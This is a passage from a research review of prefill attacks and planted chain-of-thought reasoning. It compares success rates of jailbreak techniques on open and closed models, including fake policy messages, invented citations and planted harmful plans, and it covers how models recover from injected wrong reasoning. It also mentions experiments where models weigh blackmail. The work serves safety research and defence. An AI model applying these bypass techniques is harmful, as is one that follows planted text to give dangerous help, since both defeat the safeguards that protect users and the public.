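Training on 256 examples almost eliminated the prefill effect, which is impressive, but the test was close to the training. The model had practised recovering from up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and the researchers tested it on at most 40 tokens of the same sort of text. The test doesn't show that it would recover from a longer opening, or from one that argued for helping. The optimised text, which the training didn't target, still worked about half as often as before.

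Later work suggests that common training methods don't solve the problem. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers in three models. It compared a standard method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, with a new method that introduces its training examples in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, the new method's suppression was 2.7 times as strong on average. The models trained in stages also resisted prefills better.

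### Prefills on fifty open models

Qi and colleagues tested a single kind of prefill on models that are now old. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 kinds on 50 models from six developers. All were open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. The main test used 179 clearly harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

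For each request, the researchers had another model write five versions of nearly every kind of prefill. They counted a kind as successful if any of its five versions worked. They also report how often at least one of the 115 attempts worked. Two judge models had to agree that an answer gave substantial help, and neither saw the prefill.

Repeating a request this many times can turn a small chance of success into a high success rate. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of working, about 90% of requests would get through at least once in 115 attempts. With a 20% chance per attempt, about 67% would get through at least once in five. The comparison with direct requests is still fair, because Struppek and colleagues also made each direct request 115 times. But the rates measure how often a persistent attacker succeeds, and are a weaker guide to how strongly one prefill affects one answer.

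Every model was vulnerable. With the most effective single kind of prefill, the attack success rate was 74% on Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and over 90% on DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and the non-reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. With all 23 kinds available, the rate was close to 100% on nearly all models. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was the most resistant, at about 32% with the most effective kind and 75% with all 23.

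Models that resisted direct requests did not always resist prefills. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the models that refused direct requests most reliably, yet with prefills it was also among those above 90%. Attackers had much less need for prefills with DeepSeek-R1, which gave a harmful answer to 83% of the direct requests at least once in 115 tries. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family, and in one Qwen family they were less resistant.

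The content of the prefill made a big difference. These are average success rates over six recent models, with five attempts per request:

| What the prefill does | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitates an internal system message or policy | 73.7% |
| Cites invented scholarship on the subject | 67.5% |
| Signals that a set of instructions has begun | 67.3% |
| Agrees to the specific request | 47.1% |
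| Agrees to help, without naming the request | 19.6% |

The simplest prefill attack therefore no longer works very well. Developers may have trained recent models to recover from stock phrases of agreement, which have been public knowledge for years, or the phrases may give a model little to continue from. The prefill may not account for all of the 19.6%, because some of these models occasionally answer the same requests without one.

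Struppek and colleagues compared prefills with a cruder method, editing a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. With five attempts and no prefill, the edited GPT-OSS-120B answered 98.3% of the requests, and the edited Qwen3-Next answered 78.2% with reasoning and 91.6% without. Prefills achieved roughly the same rates on the unedited models, but with 115 attempts. On GPT-OSS-120B the prefilled answers were usually better, but the edited Qwen models usually gave fuller answers than the prefilled ones, so a prefill probably doesn't undo all of the Qwen models' safety training.

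### What happened in reasoning models

In reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues usually put the prefill at the start of the chain of thought. On the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, a successful attack typically produced harmful content in the reasoning, but the visible answer was often a refusal. The researchers still counted these cases as successes. That makes sense for open-weight models, since the person running one can read its reasoning, but the success rates therefore include many attacks where the visible answer was safe.

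GPT-OSS-120B was much harder to manipulate in this way. With the opening in its reasoning, it gave harmful help on only 25% of the requests, even over all 115 attempts. It usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. When the researchers left the reasoning empty and put the opening in the visible answer, the rate rose to at least 99%.

This is better evidence that reasoning protects a model than the experiments by Meincke and colleagues could provide, because the same model was tested with and without reasoning. But the opening was placed in the reasoning in one condition and in the answer in the other, so reasoning was not the only difference. The protection is also fragile, since prefills that imitated the model's own way of assessing a request, which combine an opening with planted reasoning, succeeded on 92.2% of requests.

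Skipping the reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B less capable as well as less safe. It scored 96.2% on a set of maths problems without a prefill, and almost every kind of prefill lowered that score by 10 to 54 percentage points when the reasoning was empty. This loss of capability offers little protection against misuse, since a harmful request that depends on recalling facts may need hardly any reasoning.

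### How developers have responded

Companies that run their models on their own servers can block prefilling, in which a customer writes the start of the model's answer. Anthropic used to recommend prefilling for routine purposes such as controlling the format of answers, though it didn't support the practice when the model reasoned before answering. A request that prefills an answer from Claude Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 now returns an error. Anthropic tells developers to use the system prompt, which holds a product's standing instructions to the model, instead.

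The restriction began with earlier models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report published on 1 September, the company has not made prefills of unfinished turns generally available to outside users for Opus 4.6 or any newer model. (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.)

Anthropic also tests for "full-turn prefill susceptibility". An investigator model inserts harmful turns into the conversation as if the tested model had written them, and a judge model scores the behaviour that follows. The test is part of an audit of about 4,100 sessions per model. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Claude Opus 5 and less susceptible than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

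Despite the name, this mostly tests how a model responds to invented earlier turns. The model starts a new turn, where safety training should be strongest, and Anthropic describes prefilling an unfinished turn as the more powerful technique. A low score would therefore be weak evidence of how the model continues an answer that someone else has begun.

The score also doesn't isolate consistency pressure, because the audit doesn't compare each session with an otherwise identical one that lacks the injected turns. Mythos 5.1 scored worse than Opus 5 and better than the other two models on misaligned behaviour in general, so its place in the prefill ranking could reflect that and have little to do with how it treats words attributed to it.

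When a customer sends back a model's earlier reasoning, Anthropic now also checks that it comes with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. Its stated concern is distillation, training a rival model on another model's outputs. But the check should also make it harder to move genuine reasoning into a different conversation.

None of these restrictions can protect a model that people run themselves. For open-weight models, the defence has to be in the model, so Struppek and colleagues want developers to give prefills more attention in training.

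### What an opening commits a model to

The continuation explanation predicts nearly everything about the basic attack. A model that treated the opening as its own promise would behave the same way, so a high success rate can't show that the model treated it as a promise.

The clearest evidence that commitment is unnecessary comes from base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to refuse harmful requests or act as an assistant. Qi and colleagues made two of them begin their answers with a refusal, and tested several wordings. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% on Llama-2-7B, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% on Gemma-7B. These models had no assistant character to stay consistent with, and continued the refusals because refusals normally continue that way.

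The raw models may still have picked up speakers' habit of standing by what they have said, but these experiments can't test that, because they never attribute the same opening to someone else while keeping it in the same position.

The differences between kinds of prefill are more informative. Of the five in the table, a general agreement to help is the purest commitment, and it worked least often. Agreeing to the specific request worked better, which could be because the promise is more definite or because the opening leaves fewer ways to continue. An invented policy or citation contains no promise, yet both worked better than either form of agreement. They may work by suggesting that the request is legitimate, which would fit the information explanation, or by making the text look like a document in which the harmful content belongs.

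The words' position also seems to matter a great deal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looked for signs of harm in models' internal activations partway through an answer. The signal was weak at the latest word of the answer. It was much clearer when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens a model's turn, and it grew clearer as the harmful answer got longer. The text before the marker was the same in both cases and still appeared to be the model's own, so a change of author can't explain the difference.

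The refusals that followed harmful reasoning are the hardest result to reconcile with commitment. Before the visible answer began, these models had often written detailed help themselves, far beyond the few words that someone else had supplied. If their earlier acts had committed them, the answer should have been harmful too. They refused at the start of the answer, where Qi and colleagues found that safety training has most of its effect.

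## Harmful reasoning planted before the answer

In their main attacks on reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues planted only the beginning of the chain of thought. Planting all of it tests consistency pressure more literally, because the model then appears to have considered a harmful request, decided to help and worked out how. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) tested this on three models. Planted reasoning did almost nothing by itself, but on two of the models it made a large difference when the first words of the answer were planted too.

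### Six combinations

The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of plainly harmful instructions. They sent each request to every model in six ways, for 1,800 cases in total. They either planted harmful reasoning or left it out, and combined each option with one of three openings: none, a fixed phrase of agreement, or a phrase that agreed to the specific request.

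The planted reasoning came from Wizard-Vicuna-30B, a much weaker model without refusal training. For each request, it wrote a step-by-step plan in the first person. The researchers ended every plan with the same sentence to discourage the tested model from reasoning further.

DeepSeek V4 Flash was also the judge, and it read only the text that the tested model had added. An answer counted as a success if it was harmful enough, even if a refusal followed. It counted as partial if the model wrote more than a sentence of harmful content and then stopped. One of the researchers rescored the 100 answers in one DeepSeek condition by hand and agreed with the judge on 92. Nobody checked the scores for the other two models this way.

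The table shows the success rate in each condition, with partial successes in brackets.

| What the researchers planted | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Fixed opening | 78% (1%) | 19% (22%) | 1% (2%) |
| Tailored opening | 83% (0%) | 56% (2%) | 1% (1%) |
| Reasoning only | 1% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Reasoning and fixed opening | 99% (0%) | 65% (3%) | 1% (8%) |
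| Reasoning and tailored opening | 97% (0%) | 76% (1%) | 0% (5%) |

Each percentage comes from about 100 answers, one per request, so gaps of a few points mean little. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's 65%, for example, runs from about 55% to 74%. The jump from 19% to 65% is far too big to be chance.

Haiku 4.5 never passed 1%, although at least one of the persuasion tactics described earlier worked well on it. Planted reasoning may have had a slight effect, since partial successes rose from 3 to 13 across the 200 answers with an opening, but these numbers are small.

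### Starting an answer and carrying on with it

On DeepSeek, planted reasoning added nothing without an opening, 46 points with the fixed opening and 20 points with the tailored one. This pattern is easier to understand by splitting a harmful answer into the two steps of the earlier invented example:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{agreeing start}) \times P(\text{carry on} \mid \text{agreeing start})$$

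The success rate is the chance that the model starts to agree, multiplied by the chance that it carries on once it has started. A planted opening sets the first chance to 1, so the success rate then equals the second. With the fixed opening, DeepSeek carried on 19% of the time without planted reasoning and 65% of the time with it. Without an opening, the success rate stays close to zero if the model almost never starts to agree by itself.

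The results also put a rough limit on how often DeepSeek started to agree after reasoning alone. None of its 100 answers in that condition was harmful, so the true rate of harmful answers is probably below 3%. If DeepSeek would carry on from its own agreement as often as from a planted one, which is 65% of the time, then it started to agree in fewer than about 5% of cases.

The planted reasoning made DeepSeek much less likely to change course once it had begun a harmful answer. With only the fixed opening, 41 of its 100 answers contained more than a sentence of harmful content, and the model broke off in 22 of those. When the reasoning was planted as well, 68 answers did so, and the model broke off in only 3.

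Brůna and colleagues call planted reasoning alone "essentially inert", which is a fair description of the threat, but the experiment can't rule out a small effect. With the fixed opening, the reasoning multiplied DeepSeek's odds of a harmful answer by about 8. If DeepSeek's true rate with nothing planted were 0.1%, the same multiplier would raise it only to 0.8%, and a test with 100 requests would produce no harmful answers nearly half the time. The Gemini results are somewhat better evidence of a real interaction between the reasoning and the opening. The smaller of Gemini's two odds ratios, 6.6, would have raised its 1% baseline to about 6%, and the observed rate was still 1%, though that baseline reflects a single harmful answer.

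### Finished thoughts and unfinished sentences

Brůna and colleagues suggest that the result comes from how the planted text ends. The reasoning ends with a complete sentence, so many continuations are possible, including a refusal. The fixed opening stops mid-sentence, so few continuations fit, and nearly all of them comply. The team did not measure the probabilities of these continuations.

Other researchers have measured something close. The usual measure of how open the next token is, entropy, is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more of them:

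$$H = -\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$$

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) calculated this for four reasoning models on competition maths problems that they got wrong. Depending on the model, average entropy was between 0.60 and 0.99 just after a paragraph break and between 0.27 and 0.41 elsewhere. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that the most predictable tokens tend to complete a word or part of a sentence, while the least predictable ones link one step of reasoning to the next. So models have more freedom at the end of a thought than in the middle of one, at least in ordinary reasoning.

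Freedom alone doesn't explain why the models refused. If the finished reasoning had left the choice between helping and refusing open, some answers should have gone each way, but 299 of 300 answers across the three models did not help. So even if many first words were possible, something must have strongly favoured refusal at that point. Safety training would explain this, since Qi and colleagues found that it acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer.

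A model's own reasoning also seems to have more influence on whether it complies or refuses than this explanation suggests. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. Each model wrote five chains of thought per request and then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than the full set of answers to the same request. For some requests, one chain almost always led to compliance and another almost always led to refusal.

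Those chains of thought were finished too, and the models could still have begun their answers in many ways. Yet when GPT-OSS-20B's answers were given compliance scores from 0 to 1, the scores for answers from the same chain had an average standard deviation of only 0.003. The spread is small partly because that model refuses most such requests anyway. Even so, reaching the end of a chain of thought evidently doesn't by itself make compliance uncertain again.

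The tailored openings worked better than the fixed one on DeepSeek, by 56% to 19%, and about equally well on Gemini. Judging by the published examples, the fixed opening stops just before the thing it promises, while the tailored ones name that thing and lack little more than punctuation. If only the stopping point mattered, the tailored openings should work less well, because they should leave the model *more* ways to continue. So what an opening says apparently matters too.

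### A direct comparison, in the wrong place

The cleanest test would end the same planted text either with a complete sentence or partway through one. Brůna and colleagues used only finished reasoning and didn't try a finished opening, so they can't separate the two. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) came closer. It compared 210 complete harmful questions with versions that trailed off into a phrase inviting completion, mostly on small open models.

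On average, models gave harmful answers to 26.4% of the complete questions and 38.4% of the unfinished ones, counting any answer that the judge rated above zero for harm. With a stricter cut-off halfway up the scale, the rates were 13.8% and 25.0%, so the gap was nearly the same. When a model refused an unfinished question, it usually completed the sentence first, which is good evidence that a sentence in progress can delay a refusal.

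This is weaker evidence about planted reasoning, because the unfinished text was in the user's request, not the model's turn. The size of the gap also depended on the format. When Kim and colleagues added the markers of an ordinary chat, the gap shrank from 25 points to 1.5 on Llama-3.1-8B but grew from about 8 to 23 on Qwen3-4B. Some of the unfinished phrases worked less well than a complete question, so leaving the text unfinished is not enough, and it also has to lead toward something harmful.

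### The start of an answer

A rival explanation is that the models refused because they were starting an answer, whether or not the reasoning before it ended neatly. Experiments in *Any-Depth Alignment* support this. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time when its turn already contained 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens a model's turn, Claude refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. The researchers cut the harmful text after a fixed number of tokens, presumably often mid-sentence, so the model didn't need a finished sentence to refuse.

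This fits the DeepSeek result well. The researchers planted the reasoning where DeepSeek's real reasoning goes, so the model then had to start a visible answer. Gemini and Haiku don't let outsiders edit their reasoning, so the researchers wrote the planted reasoning into the visible answer and formatted it to look like reasoning. For these two models, the answer had technically begun before the harmful plan did.

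Gemini still refused after the plan 99% of the time, but it followed a short opening in the same position 78% of the time. This is the experiment's best evidence for the finished-thought explanation, because both texts were part of the visible answer. It isn't decisive, because Gemini may have treated the imitation of a finished chain of thought as a real one and taken it as a cue to start again.

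### Whether the reasoning passed for the model's own

Planted reasoning can create a commitment only if the model treats it as its own, and there is reason to doubt that these models did. A much weaker model wrote the reasoning in a style they would probably never use, and it included bad intentions that they would rarely state so openly.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured the effect of this kind of mismatch. They inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were considering blackmail or whistleblowing, mostly to discourage those actions. Sentences that the researchers wrote by hand or copied from another model had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour completely.

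Copying the model's own sentences from a different run also had little effect, so matching its style wasn't enough. The sentence had to be one the model might have written next. These were single sentences, whereas Brůna and colleagues planted a whole plan, which had its own context. But if foreign sentences usually have little influence, finding no effect from foreign reasoning is weak evidence about the effect of a model's own reasoning.

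Style can matter a great deal even when the forged reasoning is in a user's message. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that such reasoning succeeded 61% of the time when it sounded like the target model, but only 10% when they rephrased the same argument in a neutral style. Struppek and colleagues likewise succeeded on 54.8% of requests to the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next when they modelled the planted reasoning on that model's own, 22.4 percentage points more than with the best generic prefill. Other reasoning models have followed planted reasoning too, so Brůna and colleagues' result can't be a general rule.

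The requests made it especially hard for planted reasoning alone to succeed. AdvBench consists of requests that almost any trained model will refuse, and the three models refused 299 of 300 when nothing was planted. An influence that could change a model's response to a borderline request might not show up at all on these.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, provides some evidence that how harmful a request looks to a model affects whether the model refuses it. Kwon trained a simple classifier to estimate, from a small model's internal activations, how harmful a request looked to the model. With a weakened opening, the model refused 41 of 70 requests and complied with the other 29. In a random pair of one refused and one granted request, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. The length of the request and the number of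 alarming words in it predicted almost nothing about refusal. Planted reasoning might therefore work better on requests that seem less harmful to the model.

### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations predict refusals when nothing is planted. They differ on the other five conditions.

| What is planted | If commitment | If continuation | If information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opening | Some rise, from a vague promise | Large rise, since the sentence needs an ending | Little change, since the opening contains no facts |
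| Tailored opening | Larger rise, from a definite promise | Large rise, since the opening names what comes next | Little change, since it mostly repeats the request |
| Reasoning only | Clear rise, since the model seems to have decided | Anything from no rise to a clear one, depending on how the reasoning ends | A rise, if the model lacked a plan or now thinks the request legitimate |
| Reasoning and fixed opening | More than with either alone | More than with the opening alone, since the plan shows how to go on | About the same as with reasoning only |
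| Reasoning and tailored opening | The highest rate | A little more than with the opening alone | About the same as with reasoning only |

The simplest version of the commitment explanation is that a model acts on a decision because it appears in its chain of thought. This version fails when only reasoning is planted, because the planted reasoning contained both a decision and a plan, so the model should have helped at least sometimes. The explanation could still be true if only reasoning that passes for the model's own creates a commitment, since the planted reasoning in this experiment probably didn't.

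Information alone can't explain the results either. The same plan led to harmful answers only when it came with an opening. The fixed opening, which contains no information about the task, raised Gemini's success rate from 1% to 78%.

The continuation explanation fits best, though partly because it predicts so little about reasoning alone. Kwon found more specific support for it with planted openings. Models draw on earlier text through attention, and Kwon blocked the early part of an answer from attending to the planted opening. In a small model without safety training, this reduced the share of answers with harmful content from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other text left it at 64%. Since that model had no refusal training to overcome, the opening must work at least partly by influencing the text that follows it, as any text does.

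Once an answer has begun, however, all three explanations could account for the reasoning's extra effect. DeepSeek may have continued because it seemed to have already decided, because text that sets out a plan and then agrees to it normally goes on to carry it out, or because the plan gave it something to write. The judge ignored the planted text itself, but an answer that merely restated the plan could still count as a success.

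It would help to separate these possibilities if the same plan were moved to the user's message while the opening stayed in the model's turn. DeepSeek would then have the same material without appearing to have produced it. If success stayed near 65%, the plan's content would be enough to explain the gain. If success fell toward 19%, the cause could be that the plan no longer appeared to be DeepSeek's own, or only that it no longer came right before the answer.

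## Wrong reasoning planted in the middle of a problem

Experiments with harmful requests are hard to interpret because safety training can hide the planted text's influence. Maths problems avoid this because the model has no reason to refuse, and anyone can check the answer. In Tsui's experiments, most reasoning models corrected a simple mistake in their own unfinished answer. But reasoning models did badly when Yang, Lee and colleagues planted whole lines of unhelpful reasoning in the chain of thought (*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, 2025).

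### Four kinds of unhelpful thought

The main tests used five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller open models on the output of its reasoning model R1. The five models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some tests also used models from two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. The 2,064 questions came from five public datasets in maths, science and programming.

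One question concerns a polynomial $p(x)$ of degree 5 for which $p(n) = n/(n^2-1)$ when $n$ is 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. The task is to find $p(8)$. One way to solve it starts from the expression $(x^2-1)p(x) - x$, which has degree 7 and is zero at all six given points. So for some numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$(x^2-1)\,p(x) - x = (ax+b)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)(x-5)(x-6)(x-7)$$

At $x=1$ and $x=-1$ the term with $p(x)$ disappears, which gives $a = -29/40320$ and $b = -27/40320$. At $x=8$ the equation becomes $63\,p(8) - 8 = -37/8$, so $p(8) = 3/56$.

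Yang and colleagues illustrate the four kinds of thought with this question:

| Kind of thought | Example |
|---|---|
| Uninformative | Rambling that announces an answer without mentioning the problem |
| Irrelevant | A solution to a question about photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | A solution for a polynomial of degree 3 that matches the formula from 2 to 5, ending with $p(6) = 1/15$ |
| Incorrect | An attempt at the right question, ending with $p(8) = 1/9$ |

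The misdirecting thought is particularly hard to catch because 1/15 is the correct answer to the question it restates. A model could recheck the algebra and find no error. It would have to compare the restated question with the user's message, where the numbers are different.

The researchers wrote the uninformative thoughts by hand and took the others from R1-Distill models. The incorrect thoughts came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they left out of the main tests. They cut some thoughts to the first 10%, 33% or 66% of their length. In every case they left the chain of thought open, so the model being tested could change its reasoning before answering.

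### Recognition without recovery

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues showed the models a question and a thought, and asked whether the thought was useful. For irrelevant thoughts, the prompt asked whether the thought solved the given question or a different one, and the large models almost always answered correctly. All the models were much worse at recognising incorrect thoughts, which requires checking the solution or solving the problem again.

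Models could recognise a bad thought and still fail to recover from it. Every model averaged above 70% when it reasoned without interference. Accuracy fell with all four kinds of planted thought, most severely with irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting ones. In the worst case it fell by 92% of its original value, which would take a model from 80% to about 6%.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the recognition test specified what to look for. When the thought was in their own reasoning, they had to check it without being asked. But adding an instruction to look for mistakes in earlier thoughts changed accuracy by only −5 to +2 percentage points, so a general reminder wasn't enough.

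The researchers also read 30 failures and 30 successes of the 70B model from tests in which they had planted the first tenth of an irrelevant thought. In 28 of the failures, the model continued the planted line of thought. In the other two, it returned to the right question but made a mistake. The model questioned itself at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but only about details of the wrong problem, so the planted text also determines what these models check.

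In 16 of the 30 successes, the model noticed while reasoning that the planted thought was about something else. In nine, it worked through the right question in its visible answer, and in five it reached the right answer by chance. The nine resemble the cases where models wrote harmful reasoning and then refused, since starting again in the answer gave the model an opportunity to change course.

Larger models recovered less well from short irrelevant thoughts. The smallest R1-Distill model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and the other two families showed a similar pattern. With full-length irrelevant thoughts, size made little difference. Perhaps larger models are better at picking up a topic from a few sentences and continuing it, which would fit the continuation explanation. Unfamiliar style probably doesn't explain the R1-Distill result, because the thoughts came from models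 in that family.

Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the thought helped more than the instruction did. It raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, and by 2 to 13 points for the others. Accuracy on the two kinds that gained most was still at best about half of what the models achieved without interference. Position may explain part of the phrase's advantage over the instruction, because the phrase was closer to the point where the model took over, while the instruction came before the thought, in the user's message.

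Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 200 harmful requests, each planted in the model's reasoning while the user asked something harmless. The smallest model in each family was again the most robust. When the researchers put the harmful request in the user's message, larger R1-Distill models were more robust than smaller ones. That reversal suggests that resisting a harmful request from a user and ignoring one in the chain of thought are different abilities. However, the two versions also differed in that only the planted one gave the model a harmless question to return to.

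### Interfering with a model's own reasoning

A model asked about a polynomial would hardly ever start thinking about photosynthesis on its own. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) objected that Yang and colleagues' test is more like an attack, because it doesn't use the model's own reasoning. They instead took correct chains of thought from nine open reasoning models and interfered with each at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through.

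Von Recum and colleagues tried seven kinds of interference. Some were misleading, such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the opening of a thought about an unrelated topic. Others were harmless paraphrases or meaningless noise. The model then continued its reasoning eight times, and they counted it as robust if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

The models nearly always recovered. Larger models generally did better, and interference did more damage early than late. The results may differ from Yang and colleagues' partly because all nine models had already solved every problem in the test. The context also still contained some of the model's own correct reasoning, which it could return to. In one example, a model followed an unrelated thought for a few steps, identified the digression, and went back to the problem.

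Models often needed a lot of extra text to recover. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made the rest of QwQ-32B's reasoning 167% longer than the original on average, even though it was one of the most robust models.

In another experiment, one model began the reasoning, the researchers interfered 30% of the way through, and a different model continued it. The table shows the share of problems on which most continuations were correct.

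| Model that continued | Begun by R1-Distill 1.5B | Begun by R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Begun by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

Success depended far more on which model continued the reasoning than on which had started it. All of the original reasoning had been leading toward the right answer, so if models were more inclined to stick with reasoning they had produced themselves, they should have done noticeably better with their own. The two larger models did only slightly better with their own, and the smallest did slightly worse. However, as with the borrowed conversations in Weng and colleagues' experiment, the text always appeared in the model's own turn, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of *attributing* it to someone else.

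Paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its meaning lowered accuracy most consistently. The paraphrase removed many expressions of doubt, which appeared in 6.8% of paraphrased sentences, compared with the usual 15.3%. The models then expressed doubt in only 7.6% of the sentences they wrote themselves. On several models, an early paraphrase also shortened the reasoning by about 60%.

The paraphrase result is good evidence for the continuation explanation. The paraphrase added no false information and didn't commit the model to any new claim, yet the model continued in the same confident manner and made more mistakes. Doubt seems to help with recovery, but it isn't sufficient. Adding "Wait" after an unrelated thought improved robustness on logic problems by 20.5 points when the interference came early. After a wrong step or an invented fact, the improvement was only about one point, partly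 because the models already recovered from most of these.

### Edits by hand and sentences from the model

Macar and colleagues address the same objection in their experiments on blackmail and whistleblowing. For each insertion, they had the model write many candidate next sentences and kept those with the meaning they wanted, such as doubt or an ethical concern. These sentences shifted the model's decisions far more than handwritten ones, so experiments with handwritten text could underestimate the influence of a model's own reasoning.

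That pattern was less clear in maths. Macar and colleagues measured how often an inserted sentence had no visible effect on the text immediately after it, and how often it changed the model's plan:

| Problem and source of the sentence | No effect | Changed the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail, resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% |
| Maths, handwritten | 9.2% | 64.7% |
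| Maths, resampled | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In maths, the model ignored handwritten sentences less often than its own resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context, which seems reasonable. "Check the sign" makes sense in almost any calculation, but an ethical objection has to fit the plan under consideration. However, the resampled sentences had a slightly larger average effect in maths, scoring 3.84 against 3.49 on a separate scale from 0 to 5, so neither kind was clearly stronger.

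The more serious problem with Yang and colleagues' experiment is that some of their planted thoughts hardly ever arise naturally, not that the thoughts were too weak or too strong. Their irrelevant thoughts are better evidence of how a model responds when someone else inserts text into its reasoning than of how it handles its own mistakes.

### Starting from the model's own mistakes

Two 2025 experiments used the model's own wrong reasoning, unedited. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) took a model's wrong answers to competition maths problems that the model sometimes solved, kept the first 15% of each answer, and had the model continue from there 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the model started from scratch, even for QwQ-32B, which had recovered well from outside interference in von Recum and colleagues' test.

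Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, ran a similar test but also used beginnings from correct answers. A wrong beginning lowered accuracy by up to 27.5%, and a correct one raised it by up to 20.2%. Adding "wait" and "however" after a wrong beginning recovered at most 9.2%.

Because the continuations were new, the failure of the original attempt alone can't explain the low accuracy, and the beginning itself must have made a difference. Relying on earlier reasoning is a problem when that reasoning is wrong, but it isn't a defect in itself. Models also benefited from good beginnings, and a chain of thought would be of little use to a model that ignored its earlier steps.

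Reasoning can have this effect without containing an obvious blunder. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and selected 40 cases in which it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the first few sentences of that reasoning into a new conversation without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Each step was apparently plausible enough that the model didn't backtrack.

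Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, looked for early mistakes in 484 failed attempts by four models. They found a "thinking trap", an early wrong assumption or unjustified leap that the model never corrected, in 89% of the attempts overall and in 80% of those by GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model. These figures don't show how often models get trapped, because the researchers counted only failures. An attempt in which the model made the same mistake and corrected it would usually have ended in a right answer and been excluded.

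In a better test, Chen and colleagues restarted the reasoning either just before the mistake or at a later point where the model was trying to check its work. The table shows how often the new attempts succeeded with the same computing budget.

| Model | Restarted before the mistake | Restarted at a later check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.9% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% |
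| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% |

Removing the mistake helped all three models, with odds ratios of about 1.5, 1.7 and 3, but more than four fifths of the restarted attempts still failed. The problems were probably too hard in many cases, and anchoring on an early mistake made failure more likely.

### How early a model settles on an answer

To see when a model makes up its mind, researchers can stop its reasoning after each sentence and force it to answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this with three open models on maths, logic and science problems. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence $i$, they define the "commitment boundary" as the sentence that raises confidence most:

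$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Gemma 4 often reached this boundary after only 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Self-questioning continued after that point but rarely changed the answer. The researchers had excluded questions that the models answered correctly without reasoning, so easy questions alone don't explain the early boundary.

They then changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition maths problems and forced it to answer. The model kept its original answer in 61% of cases when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered the same share after it. The difference is partly due to the test's design, because the second version left intact all of the reasoning that had produced the answer. The later reasoning also has some effect, since the model kept its answer in only 72% of cases when they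 altered half of the later numbers.

"Commitment" here means only that the answer has stopped changing, not that the model is attached to it. A model that solves a problem early and finds no errors when it checks should keep its answer.

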